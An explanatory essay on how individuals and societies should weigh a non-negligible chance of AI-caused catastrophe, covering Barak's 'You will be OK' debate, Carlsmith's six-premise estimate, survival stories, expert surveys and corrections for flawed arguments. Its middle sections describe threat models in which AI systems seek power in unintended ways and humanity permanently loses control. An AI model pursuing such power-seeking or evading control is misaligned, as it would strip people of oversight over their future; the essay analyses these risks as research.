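# How much attention a chance of AI catastrophe deserves when it is neither negligible nor certain

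## The claim that individuals should mostly not worry

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could end in catastrophe for humanity, but they disagree widely about how likely that is. They use the term p(doom) for the probability a person gives to an AI-caused disaster from which humanity would not recover. The term began as jargon in the rationalist community, a loose online group of people interested in reasoning well, and reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Much of the argument since then has been about how high the probability is. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is quite possible but far from certain still has to decide how much of their life to devote to it.

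In December 2025, Parv Mahajan, a university student who does AI safety research, described that problem in personal terms in "Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse", an essay on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. Within one semester, he wrote, the AI model Claude had gone from not understanding his homework to solving it with ease. He had stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time. He expected his own effect on the risk to be effectively zero, but he still felt that he had to try immediately. For months he had wept when he looked at a leaf or a building, because the world might end. Readers his age and younger replied that they felt the same, and one fifteen-year-old wondered whether to prepare for exams that might soon be irrelevant.

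Barak is a computer science professor at Harvard and works on OpenAI's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He read the essay and the replies and became worried about the young people there. Around the turn of the year he responded with a post, *You will be OK*.

### Barak's argument

Barak agreed that societies often prepare too little for unlikely disasters, and wrote that anyone who plans for a whole society should worry about a potential catastrophe even when its probability is small. But if doom has a probability X and nothing a private person does will change it, that person's choices matter only in the remaining 1 − X of the possibilities, and Barak thought they should focus their attention there. He cited the Cold War as a precedent, when a generation of Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of total nuclear war and went about their lives.

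Barak made an exception for dangers that a person can partly control. People can't prevent all traffic accidents, for example, but they can wear a seatbelt and stay off motorcycles. He advised taking such common-sense precautions and then putting the danger out of mind. Each precaution is either a one-time decision or a habit that soon becomes automatic, so people don't have to stay afraid to keep it up.

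He then argued more generally that companies and societies should worry about doom as long as its probability is bounded away from zero, but that individuals should spend most of their time not worrying about it as long as its probability is bounded away from one. He said that even people whose job is to lower the probability, including himself, should not spend all their time worrying, because it would harm their mental health and make them worse at the job.

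Readers challenged the assumption that X is beyond a person's control, and one called the post a "call to quietism". Barak had, however, told readers to hold governments and companies, including his own, responsible for preparing for the worst.

### What the two thresholds require

Barak did not define "doom", and writers use the word differently. Here it means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. It does not include mass unemployment, however severe, or a war that leaves some humans in control of the future. The distinction matters in this exchange because several of Barak's critics feared for their jobs at least as much as for humanity's survival. He conceded to one of them that he had addressed only part of what worries people about AI, and maybe not the most important part.

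A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It means little unless the person giving it states the outcome and a time limit. Someone who gives doom 30% by 2046 has far more reason to consider it when choosing a university degree than someone who gives it 30% over the rest of history. Each claim will be checked against three people, whose p(doom) within 20 years is 5%, 30% and 90%. These figures are far enough apart to show which conclusions depend on the number, and are not forecasts.

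"Bounded away from one" is a mathematical phrase. A quantity p is bounded away from one if it stays below one by at least some fixed margin, so that p ≤ 1 − ε for some ε greater than zero. The phrase is mainly useful for describing sequences. Every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is below one, but the sequence is not bounded away from one because it eventually gets closer to one than any fixed margin allows. A single probability doesn't change in this way. A p(doom) of 99% is one percentage point below certainty, so it is bounded away from one, just as 10% is. Similarly, a probability is bounded away from zero if p ≥ ε for some ε greater than zero, which is true of a probability of 1%.

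Taken literally, Barak's rule that individuals should mostly not worry applies to anyone who is not certain of doom, and his rule that society should worry applies whenever safety is not certain, so nearly every probability satisfies both. If "certain" means within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, both rules apply in all three running cases of 5%, 30% and 90%. If it means within 20 points, the rule for individuals no longer applies at 90% and the rule for society no longer applies at 5%, so only the 30% case satisfies both.

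Barak did not specify a margin. He had said that he did not want to enter the usual debate about p(doom), and he can avoid it because his rule holds for almost any probability. But this means the probability cannot justify the advice. If someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% should both mostly not worry, the reason must be something they share. In Barak's post, the reasons are their lack of control and what constant worry does to people.

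Barak's phrase "most of their time" is also loose. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and worries for seven of them has spent most of the day not worrying. Barak plainly had much less worry in mind, but his wording only rules out worrying for half of one's waking hours or more.

Barak has since applied the rule to a very high p(doom). In May 2026 he wrote a column, *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur*, in Harvard's student newspaper, urging the graduating class to master AI tools and, as citizens, to treat the technology critically. When the column went up on LessWrong, a reader sarcastically thanked him for the news that one can choose to live in a reality without extinction risk. Barak saw a p(doom) of 92% on the reader's profile and suggested reading the column as advice for the 8% chance that doom doesn't happen.

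The reader then divided up the 8%, assigning about five of the eight points to worlds in which governments soon ban large training runs and the publication of better algorithms. Barak concluded that his column was then relevant only to the other three, where people need advice on adapting economically to AI. The reader gave no time limit for the 92% in the exchange, so it cannot be compared directly with the 90% case. But the breakdown complicates "focus on 1 − X", because the futures without doom differ widely, and advice that suits one of them, such as learning to use the tools, may be of little use in another.

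### A prediction and a working hypothesis

Because many commenters objected to the title *You will be OK*, Barak wrote an addendum, dated 1 January 2026. He said that he obviously did not mean every reader would be OK, and that he would not trust anyone who guaranteed how AI will turn out. He meant two things by the title.

Barak predicts that the most likely outcome is a vast improvement in the lives of the vast majority of people, on the scale of the improvement since pre-industrial times. He also believes that many young LessWrong readers, probably most, are well placed to do very well if they look after their health and do not panic. As a working hypothesis, he proposes that people live day to day as if they will be OK, even though some possible outcomes are very bad for everyone. He reasons that the good outcome is the most likely and that dwelling on what people can't control is a bad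 idea in any case.

The running cases show that a person can reject Barak's prediction and still adopt the working hypothesis. Someone who puts the chance of doom within 20 years at 90% must reject the prediction, but could still adopt the hypothesis on Barak's other ground, that worrying about what we can't control gains nothing. Someone at 5% or 30% could accept the prediction, but their estimate doesn't imply it, because a future without doom can still contain a great deal of misery. Barak's forecast of vast improvement needs its own evidence.

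Who is speaking also matters more for the forecast than for the working hypothesis. Commenters suspected that AI companies attract and keep unusually optimistic people. One young reader compared Barak, a well-paid professor at a leading AI company, to someone on a hill who tells the villagers on the beach that they will be fine as a tsunami comes in. Barak accepted that he was comfortable, but said that nobody has a hill against a true existential risk, and that he was standing on a two-inch mound of sand. That is a fair answer about his stake in the outcome, but it does less to show that his forecast is free of the optimism his critics suspected, and he had told readers to be wary of the words of a middle-aged professor. The working hypothesis requires less trust, because a reader can check the reasoning without relying on Barak's judgement about AI.

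The sharpest criticism of the title, "You will be OK", came from a commenter who pointed out that it is a factual claim, and that whether a belief is useful has no bearing on whether it is true. Most of the post argued instead for a plan of action, "You shouldn't spend too much time worrying". Another reader thought that anyone who declines to discuss p(doom) should admit to something like 10% to 90%, which supports only "you might be okay".

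Barak conceded much of this but kept the short title. In the addendum, he wrote that a more accurate title would have stated his belief that readers will most likely be OK and should in any case spend most of their time acting on that assumption.

Even the longer version should apply only to personal life, as a commenter who broadly agreed with it suggested, and that seems right. The person at 30% can sensibly assume survival when choosing a flat or a course of study. If they assume it when voting, or when working on an AI company's safety team, they ignore the information most relevant to those decisions. The same commenter doubted that "most likely" settles much even in private life. Most people who take up dangerous sports do not die of them, and parents guard their children against risks far below 1%. Barak replied that this was what he had meant by seatbelts. He thereby conceded that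 an unlikely outcome can still deserve a precaution, so being the less likely outcome isn't enough reason to ignore a danger.

### Belief, attention and action

Much of the heated argument in these comments came from treating three questions as one: what to believe about doom, how much time to give it, and which actions to change because of it. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by a LessWrong writer who thinks doom very likely, had already separated them and added a question about what to feel. It points out that a person can correctly believe that doom is coming and yet try never to think about it. The writer wondered whether such a person is any better off than someone who does not believe it.

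Attention here means the share of waking time and effort a person gives to a matter, including worry, learning, planning and work. Worry means repeated thought about a bad outcome that leads to no decision or action. Barak used "worry" more broadly, which affects how his advice reads. Under the definitions here, lying in bed for two hours thinking about the same frightening forecast is worry, while spending an afternoon finding out which candidates have a position on AI regulation, and then voting, is attention without worry.

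You can't tell from a person's p(doom) how much they think about AI risk or what they do about it. Suppose two people both hold the 30% credence. One reads alarming posts about AI for two hours every evening, or 730 hours a year, and changes nothing. The other spends one eight-hour Saturday on the subject, sets up a monthly donation to a group that works on AI safety, and seldom thinks of it again. Over that year, the first person gives the risk about ninety times as much attention as the second.

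One commenter thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will kill everyone, but still finds that feeling this deeply gets in the way of reducing the risk. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is gloomier, putting the chance that things go well at perhaps 3% or 5%. It argues that the best amount of time to spend looking at doom is neither 0% nor 100%, and that most people on Earth are much too close to zero. This is compatible with Barak's advice as stated, because someone who gives the matter 2% of their waking time, about 19 minutes a day, is well above zero and still spends nearly all of the day on other things.

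How much to act on the risk is also a separate question from how much attention to give it. A commenter who had worked with hospice patients argued that people control a good deal even when they cannot control the outcome, and that it is reasonable to put family before career for a while if one's p(doom) is high. The advice to focus on 1 − X overlooks the years before a catastrophe, which belong to the X share of the possibilities. A person who dies in a catastrophe in year 15 still lives the 15 years before it, and has as much control over those years as over anything in the remaining possibilities.

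Mahajan also replied to Barak. He said he had not meant to sound resigned and intended "to win in worlds where winning is possible", while recognising that things were likely not to be okay. He thought a permanent state of emergency was very bad for a person, but that one could take the risk fully to heart and still be productive, happy and sane. Barak answered that he thought they were in agreement, and that this was easier for him because he believes things will probably be OK. The two mostly agreed on how to live but still disagreed about how likely a good outcome was.

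## How estimates of the probability of doom are formed

AI has never caused doom, so Mahajan and Barak could not settle their disagreement by counting past cases, as insurers do to estimate the chance of a house fire. Some people estimate p(doom) by breaking the question into smaller ones and multiplying the probabilities. Others judge the overall probability directly, and researchers pool such judgements in surveys. The estimates range from well under 1% to 99.99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

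### Multiplying the steps

The best-known estimate made by multiplying probabilities comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that gain and keep power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith set out six premises that would together mean a catastrophe by 2070, and gave each one a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true.

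| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
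| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. For the fifth premise, the reader has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and judge whether people there could regain control. Someone who pictures today's world instead may estimate too high or too low, because the systems that did the damage would be harder to control than today's, but governments would also be alarmed by the damage.

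Raising only the two premises Carlsmith doubted most, the third and fifth, from 40% to 65% each would increase the product from 5% to nearly 14%. He later raised his total to about 10%, but apparently did not publish new figures for the separate premises, as the health economist Alex Bates noted in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Carlsmith also said that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in ways his 5% does not cover, so someone who accepted every number in the table could still have a higher p(doom).

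If all six premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of 61% to produce the 5% total in the first of the three running cases, 82% to produce 30% in the second, and 98% to produce 90% in the third. Someone whose estimate is 90% must either be almost sure of every premise or deny that the premises are separate. Some people deny it because they think any AI much smarter than people and indifferent to them would certainly take over. On that view, most of the later premises are one claim, and discounting for each of them counts the same doubt several times.

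### Asking how humanity might survive

In a paper on what they call "survival stories", the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead with four ways humanity could survive. A scientific barrier may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals may give it no reason to destroy us, or we may manage to detect and disable any system with goals that would lead it to do so. Doom requires all four to fail, so they calculate its probability by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

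They calculated the chance of doom for several invented characters. A moderate optimist who gives each story a 50% chance of succeeding gets a 6.25% chance of doom. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Characters who trust one story more than the others fall in between, at 21.6% for one who has most faith in AI's goals turning out well and 47.9% for one who has most faith in a ban.

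Disagreements that look moderate for each story thus become enormous when the stories are combined. The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly calls this a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of *survival*. Those chances are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by less than a factor of three.) The philosophers still think the method supports a minimum chance of doom of around 5%. Suppose the two stories in which powerful AI never arrives have a combined chance of 80%. Doom then stays below 5% only if the other two stories have a combined chance of more than 75% if powerful AI does arrive, and the philosophers find serious problems with both.

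If all four stories have the same chance of succeeding, that chance is 53% at a p(doom) of 5%, 26% at 30%, and under 3% at 90%.

The survival-story method is mathematically the same as Carlsmith's, since each of his premises, if false, gives a survival story. In practice, Carlsmith's readers look for a weak premise in an argument for catastrophe, while readers of the survival stories have to say what exactly will prevent it. The list of stories may also be incomplete, and each one added lowers the estimated probability of doom.

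But the paper's totals can't be compared with Carlsmith's. The paper covers a few thousand years, so a scientific barrier has to hold for that long, not just until 2070. Its outcome also differs from doom as defined here. The philosophers count a drastic and lasting fall in the human population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but they leave out one in which AI holds political power and lets people run their own lives.

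### Why the mean and the median come apart

Carlsmith gave a single figure for each step. Bates thought this hid how far apart the mean and the median of the resulting totals can be when people are very unsure about several steps.

If two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The four possible combinations are equally likely, and their products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The mean of these products is also 25%, but the median is only 9%. One low probability makes the product low even if the other is high, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number bigger.

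Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a slightly modified version of Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, once someone has invented AI of human-level generality. He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had devised to explain why we see no alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. The risk came out below 3% in about half of the runs, and at 50% or more in around 5% of them. His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down further than they pull the median.

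Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that 1.6% or 3% is the right credence. If one of the four combinations is the true state of the world but you can't tell which, your overall chance of disaster is the average of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which is 25%. The mean is the relevant figure for anyone deciding what to do now. The median is a better guide to what they would probably learn if they could investigate, which is that things are safer than they feared, with a small chance of learning that they are much worse. Bates partly grants this, writing that the fair betting odds were open to argument and that nothing much would change for most individuals.

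His simulation also assumes that the steps are unrelated, which he called a serious weakness. If the two steps in the small example always had the same probability, either 10% or 90%, the only possible products would be 1% and 81%, and the mean would rise to 41%. The steps toward an AI catastrophe could easily be related too. If powerful systems turn out to be hard to control in the laboratory, they will probably be hard to control after release.

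### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Different groups received different wordings of the question about doom. One group of 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 5% when it kept the first wording but added a limit of 100 years.

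These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Different groups gave the answers, so no individual contradicted themselves. But naming a concrete cause seems to have doubled the median by making the outcome easier to imagine.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all the wordings, 51% of respondents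 put the risk at 10% or higher, and 26% at 25% or higher.

The two surveys show at most a modest rise in concern. The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only two points. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and with 51% of answers at or above 10%, the median would fall below 10% if a few respondents in every hundred chose a lower figure. Both surveys are also old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, compared with 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. The two samples may differ, and a view about pace is not an estimate of the probability of doom.

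People who work on catastrophic risk for a living give higher numbers. Organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in the field, asked attendees in February 2026, before the meeting, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people chose 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so a pandemic or nuclear war with either outcome would count as well.

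The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on ordinary forecasting questions, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, both if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow case, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid case, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

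A related project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), uses AI systems as the forecasters. According to the economist and *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford, they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasts aren't independent of human opinion, because AI models learn from what people write. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting one of AI Impacts' questions to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer matched that of the human researchers in December 2024. The paper warns that the models are probably echoing their training data, including published surveys of experts, so agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for either.

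Researchers at University College London did not ask for a probability. They asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 classified answers named existential risk. Another 4% concerned the alignment and control of AI, and malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Karanam presents the result as a corrective to the headlines about extinction, and it does correct the impression that AI researchers talk of little else. But it doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because a person who gives doom a 5% or even a 30% chance can still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

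### What individuals said in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Other insiders soon gave their own figures, some of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, covers a series of filmed interviews with current and former employees. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from International Business Times, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from Axios, lists older and more extreme estimates.

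| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | within a decade | International Business Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | none reported | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | none reported | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
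| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, at second hand | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | "catastrophic outcome" | none reported | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | doom, not defined | none reported | Axios |

Others decline to give a figure. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who is sceptical of such fears, said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

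### Why the numbers differ

Four of the seven estimates in the table have no reported time limit, so nobody can set them beside the running cases.

Estimates with a time limit can be roughly converted to a common period by assuming a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. On that assumption, 10% over a decade, the bottom of Hubinger's range, is about 1% a year and 19% over 20 years, which falls between the 5% and 30% cases. The summit's median of 25% by 2100 is equivalent to about 7% over 20 years. The 5%, 30% and 90% cases, also measured over 20 years, correspond to hazard rates of about 0.26%, 1.8% and 11% a year. Williams's 70% in three years implies roughly 33% a year, three times the rate in the 90% case.

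A constant rate is a crude assumption. The summit's median respondent saw an even chance that AI would be able to do nearly all of today's jobs by 2033. People who expect that probably place much of the danger in the next two decades, so 7% would be too low for them. The LEAP medians for rapid progress point to a rate that falls over time, from about 0.2% a year until 2050 to about 0.1% afterwards.

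An estimate depends on the outcome being forecast as much as on the date. LEAP's definition of catastrophe differs from doom. It would include an AI-designed virus that killed 11% of humanity, even if the survivors rebuilt and stayed in charge, but not a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction requires some way of killing the last survivors as well as a collapse that kills billions. At the summit, one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so a headline about extinction would misreport that answer.

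Some studies count much smaller harms as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing much changes. But a catastrophe there could be a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and humanity would survive either. Someone who read these figures as p(doom) would greatly overestimate how likely the experts thought doom was.

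Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of one or the other, his overall estimate would be 35% plus the chance that one of these was adopted and catastrophe happened anyway. LEAP's experts gave 2% by 2100 for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Quoting only the 10% leaves out how likely rapid progress is, and an overall forecast would presumably fall between the two figures depending on that likelihood.

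### Who answers

Even with identical wording, the average estimate depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before it began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the meantime, which could explain some of the difference. They also pointed out that people who attend an event about AI risk tend to be worried about it already.

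Professions are also self-selected. People who think doom is likely have more reason to move into AI safety than people who don't, so a poll of safety researchers will give a high number even if each of them has reasoned carefully. In Bates's survey, the 14 people who called themselves experts produced 29.6% by multiplication, compared with 18.7% for the full group. He suspected that only people who found AI very worrying would put in the time to become experts. One critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had partly chosen attendees who shared their outlook and had given them influential memos to read beforehand. An organiser agreed that the group was selected but thought the memos had less effect than the critic suggested, since many attendees had formed their views earlier.

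People who build AI may be selected in the opposite direction, because it is hard to spend a career on something you expect to kill everyone, and those who come to expect it may leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that his former employers were gambling with people's lives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this selection effect among the weaknesses of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Barak's commenters had suspected something similar of him.

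But the figures from company employees in the table are not low, partly because many of these employees work on safety teams, where both kinds of selection apply. Nanda said that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. That reasoning selects for people who think both that the danger is serious and that their own efforts help, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the rest of the company believes. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the filmed interviews, admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

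AI Impacts tried harder than anyone to avoid these problems by inviting everyone who had published in certain venues, but nine in ten of those it invited in 2024 did not reply. Among those who did, 51% put the risk at 10% or higher. The share among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of the non-respondents would have said the same, and about 95% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace and her colleagues tried to measure this sort of bias in 2023, but the response rate alone can't rule out much. The leading AI companies have also been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

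Averaging estimates from a safety forum and an AI company won't reliably cancel their biases, because nobody knows how large either bias is. We can learn more by asking which estimates would be surprising given the group that made them. A median of 25% from people who had devoted their careers to preventing catastrophe is about what we would expect. A median of 10% from a broad group of published researchers, most of whom work on other things, is more informative, though it is still based on guesses.

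### Whether the numbers are worth using

Hinton, whose own estimates are widely quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in more detail in a 2024 essay. A probability can be credible if it is based on past frequencies, as with house fires, or on a well-tested theory, as with the orbit of an asteroid. Estimates of AI doom are based on neither. They are subjective judgements expressed as numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on them.

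A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging their estimate of the probability of doom. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply about a 60% chance of that outcome, and the second's imply about 99.5%. Their estimates for each disaster differ by a factor of a hundred, but the record barely helps to show which forecaster is more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast of doom itself, because if doom happens, no one will be left to do so or in a position to care. AIRO is meant to partly address this by also including forecasts of smaller disasters, such as ones that cause a thousand deaths, which people can check and which might be informative about larger ones.

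The wording of a question also affects the answers, on doom and on other AI topics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. When experts' answers to nearly the same question differ by 56 years, it's hard to put much weight on the difference between a p(doom) of 5% and one of 10%.

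Harford says people make predictions to pass the time, to get attention or to look clever, and he wonders whether swapping p(doom) figures has become a way to avoid serious talk about regulation and defence. Even an accurate forecast can leave out an important question. He retells a story about a computer manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought hard about whether customers would want mainframes or laptops.

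All this is a good reason not to take the second digit of anyone's p(doom) seriously, but people still need a probability because their decisions imply one anyway. For example, a treaty might remove a quarter of the risk of doom but sacrifice 2% of everything doom would destroy. It is worth signing if a quarter of the probability of doom is more than 2%, so the probability must be above 8%. On those assumptions, the person at 5% should reject the treaty, and the people at 30% and 90% should accept it. A government that rejects it because it considers p(doom) unknowable acts just as it would if it believed the figure was below 8%.

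The reply is limited because the treaty's effect and cost in the example are also guesses, and someone might refuse the treaty because they doubt those numbers. A decision also shows only which side of a threshold someone is on, though often that's all anyone needs to know. The commenter who told Barak that people without a number should admit to something like 10% to 90% had given a range narrow enough to decide on this treaty, since it is worth the cost at every probability in that range. Someone whose honest range is 1% to 30% can't yet decide, so it would make sense for them to think harder about the number.

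## Why most estimates stop short of certainty

Few people who publish a p(doom) set it at 0% or 100%. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who puts his at 99.99%, leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity escapes. Whether he should leave a larger one depends mainly on how much anyone can trust an argument about machines that nobody has built yet.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for mistakes in the argument behind an estimate. When a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The figure can't include the chance of an unnoticed error in the argument, so the reader has to add it.

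The argument is either sound or unsound, and doom could happen in both cases. Call the probability of doom p if the argument is sound and q if it is not. Multiplying each by the chance of its case and adding the results gives the total:

P(doom) = P(argument sound) × p + P(argument unsound) × q

Suppose someone has an argument that doom is 99% likely, is 80% confident that the argument is sound, and would put doom at 20% if it were flawed. Their overall estimate is then (0.8 × 0.99) + (0.2 × 0.2), or about 83%, which leaves roughly a one-in-six chance of avoiding doom.

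The value of q matters because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If someone finds a flaw in one argument for catastrophe, AI is still as dangerous as the rest of the evidence suggests. The table keeps trust in the argument at 80% and varies the other two numbers.

| Probability if the argument is sound (p) | Total if q = 5% | Total if q = 20% | Total if q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 16% |
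| 5% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 28% | 40% |
| 90% | 73% | 76% | 88% |
| 99% | 80% | 83% | 95% |

With q at 20%, the correction lowers a 99% estimate by 16 percentage points but a 30% estimate by only two. Someone who trusts their argument only 80% but wants to stay at 95% has to claim that doom is about 80% likely even if the argument fails. The 5%, 30% and 90% in the running cases are final credences, which should already include this doubt, so applying the formula to them would count it twice.

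How much to trust an argument is a matter of judgement, but Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though an error can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

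An argument is sound only if its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and its calculations are all correct. In a forecast of AI doom, the theory might be that any sufficiently capable system pursues goals, and the model might be that AI companies will soon build such a system with goals nobody intended. The calculations are usually the part least likely to be wrong. Someone who is 90% confident in the theory, 90% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculations should be about 80% confident in the whole argument, and even that is generous for reasoning that nobody has been able to test.

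A second argument justifies more confidence if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%. If doom is 99% likely when either argument is sound, its overall probability rises from 83% with one argument to about 96% with both. But arguments are rarely independent when largely the same people developed them from largely the same assumptions.

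### What 99% means

A person is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Of the claims they make with 99% confidence, about one in 100 is wrong.

Odds make such figures easier to compare. A credence of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, and Yampolskiy's 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1. The running cases of 5%, 30% and 90% are odds of 1 to 19, 3 to 7 and 9 to 1. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but multiplies the odds by 11, so it takes evidence 11 times as likely to turn up in a world headed for doom as in one that isn't. Going from 99% to 99.99% takes further evidence about 100 times as likely in the doomed world.

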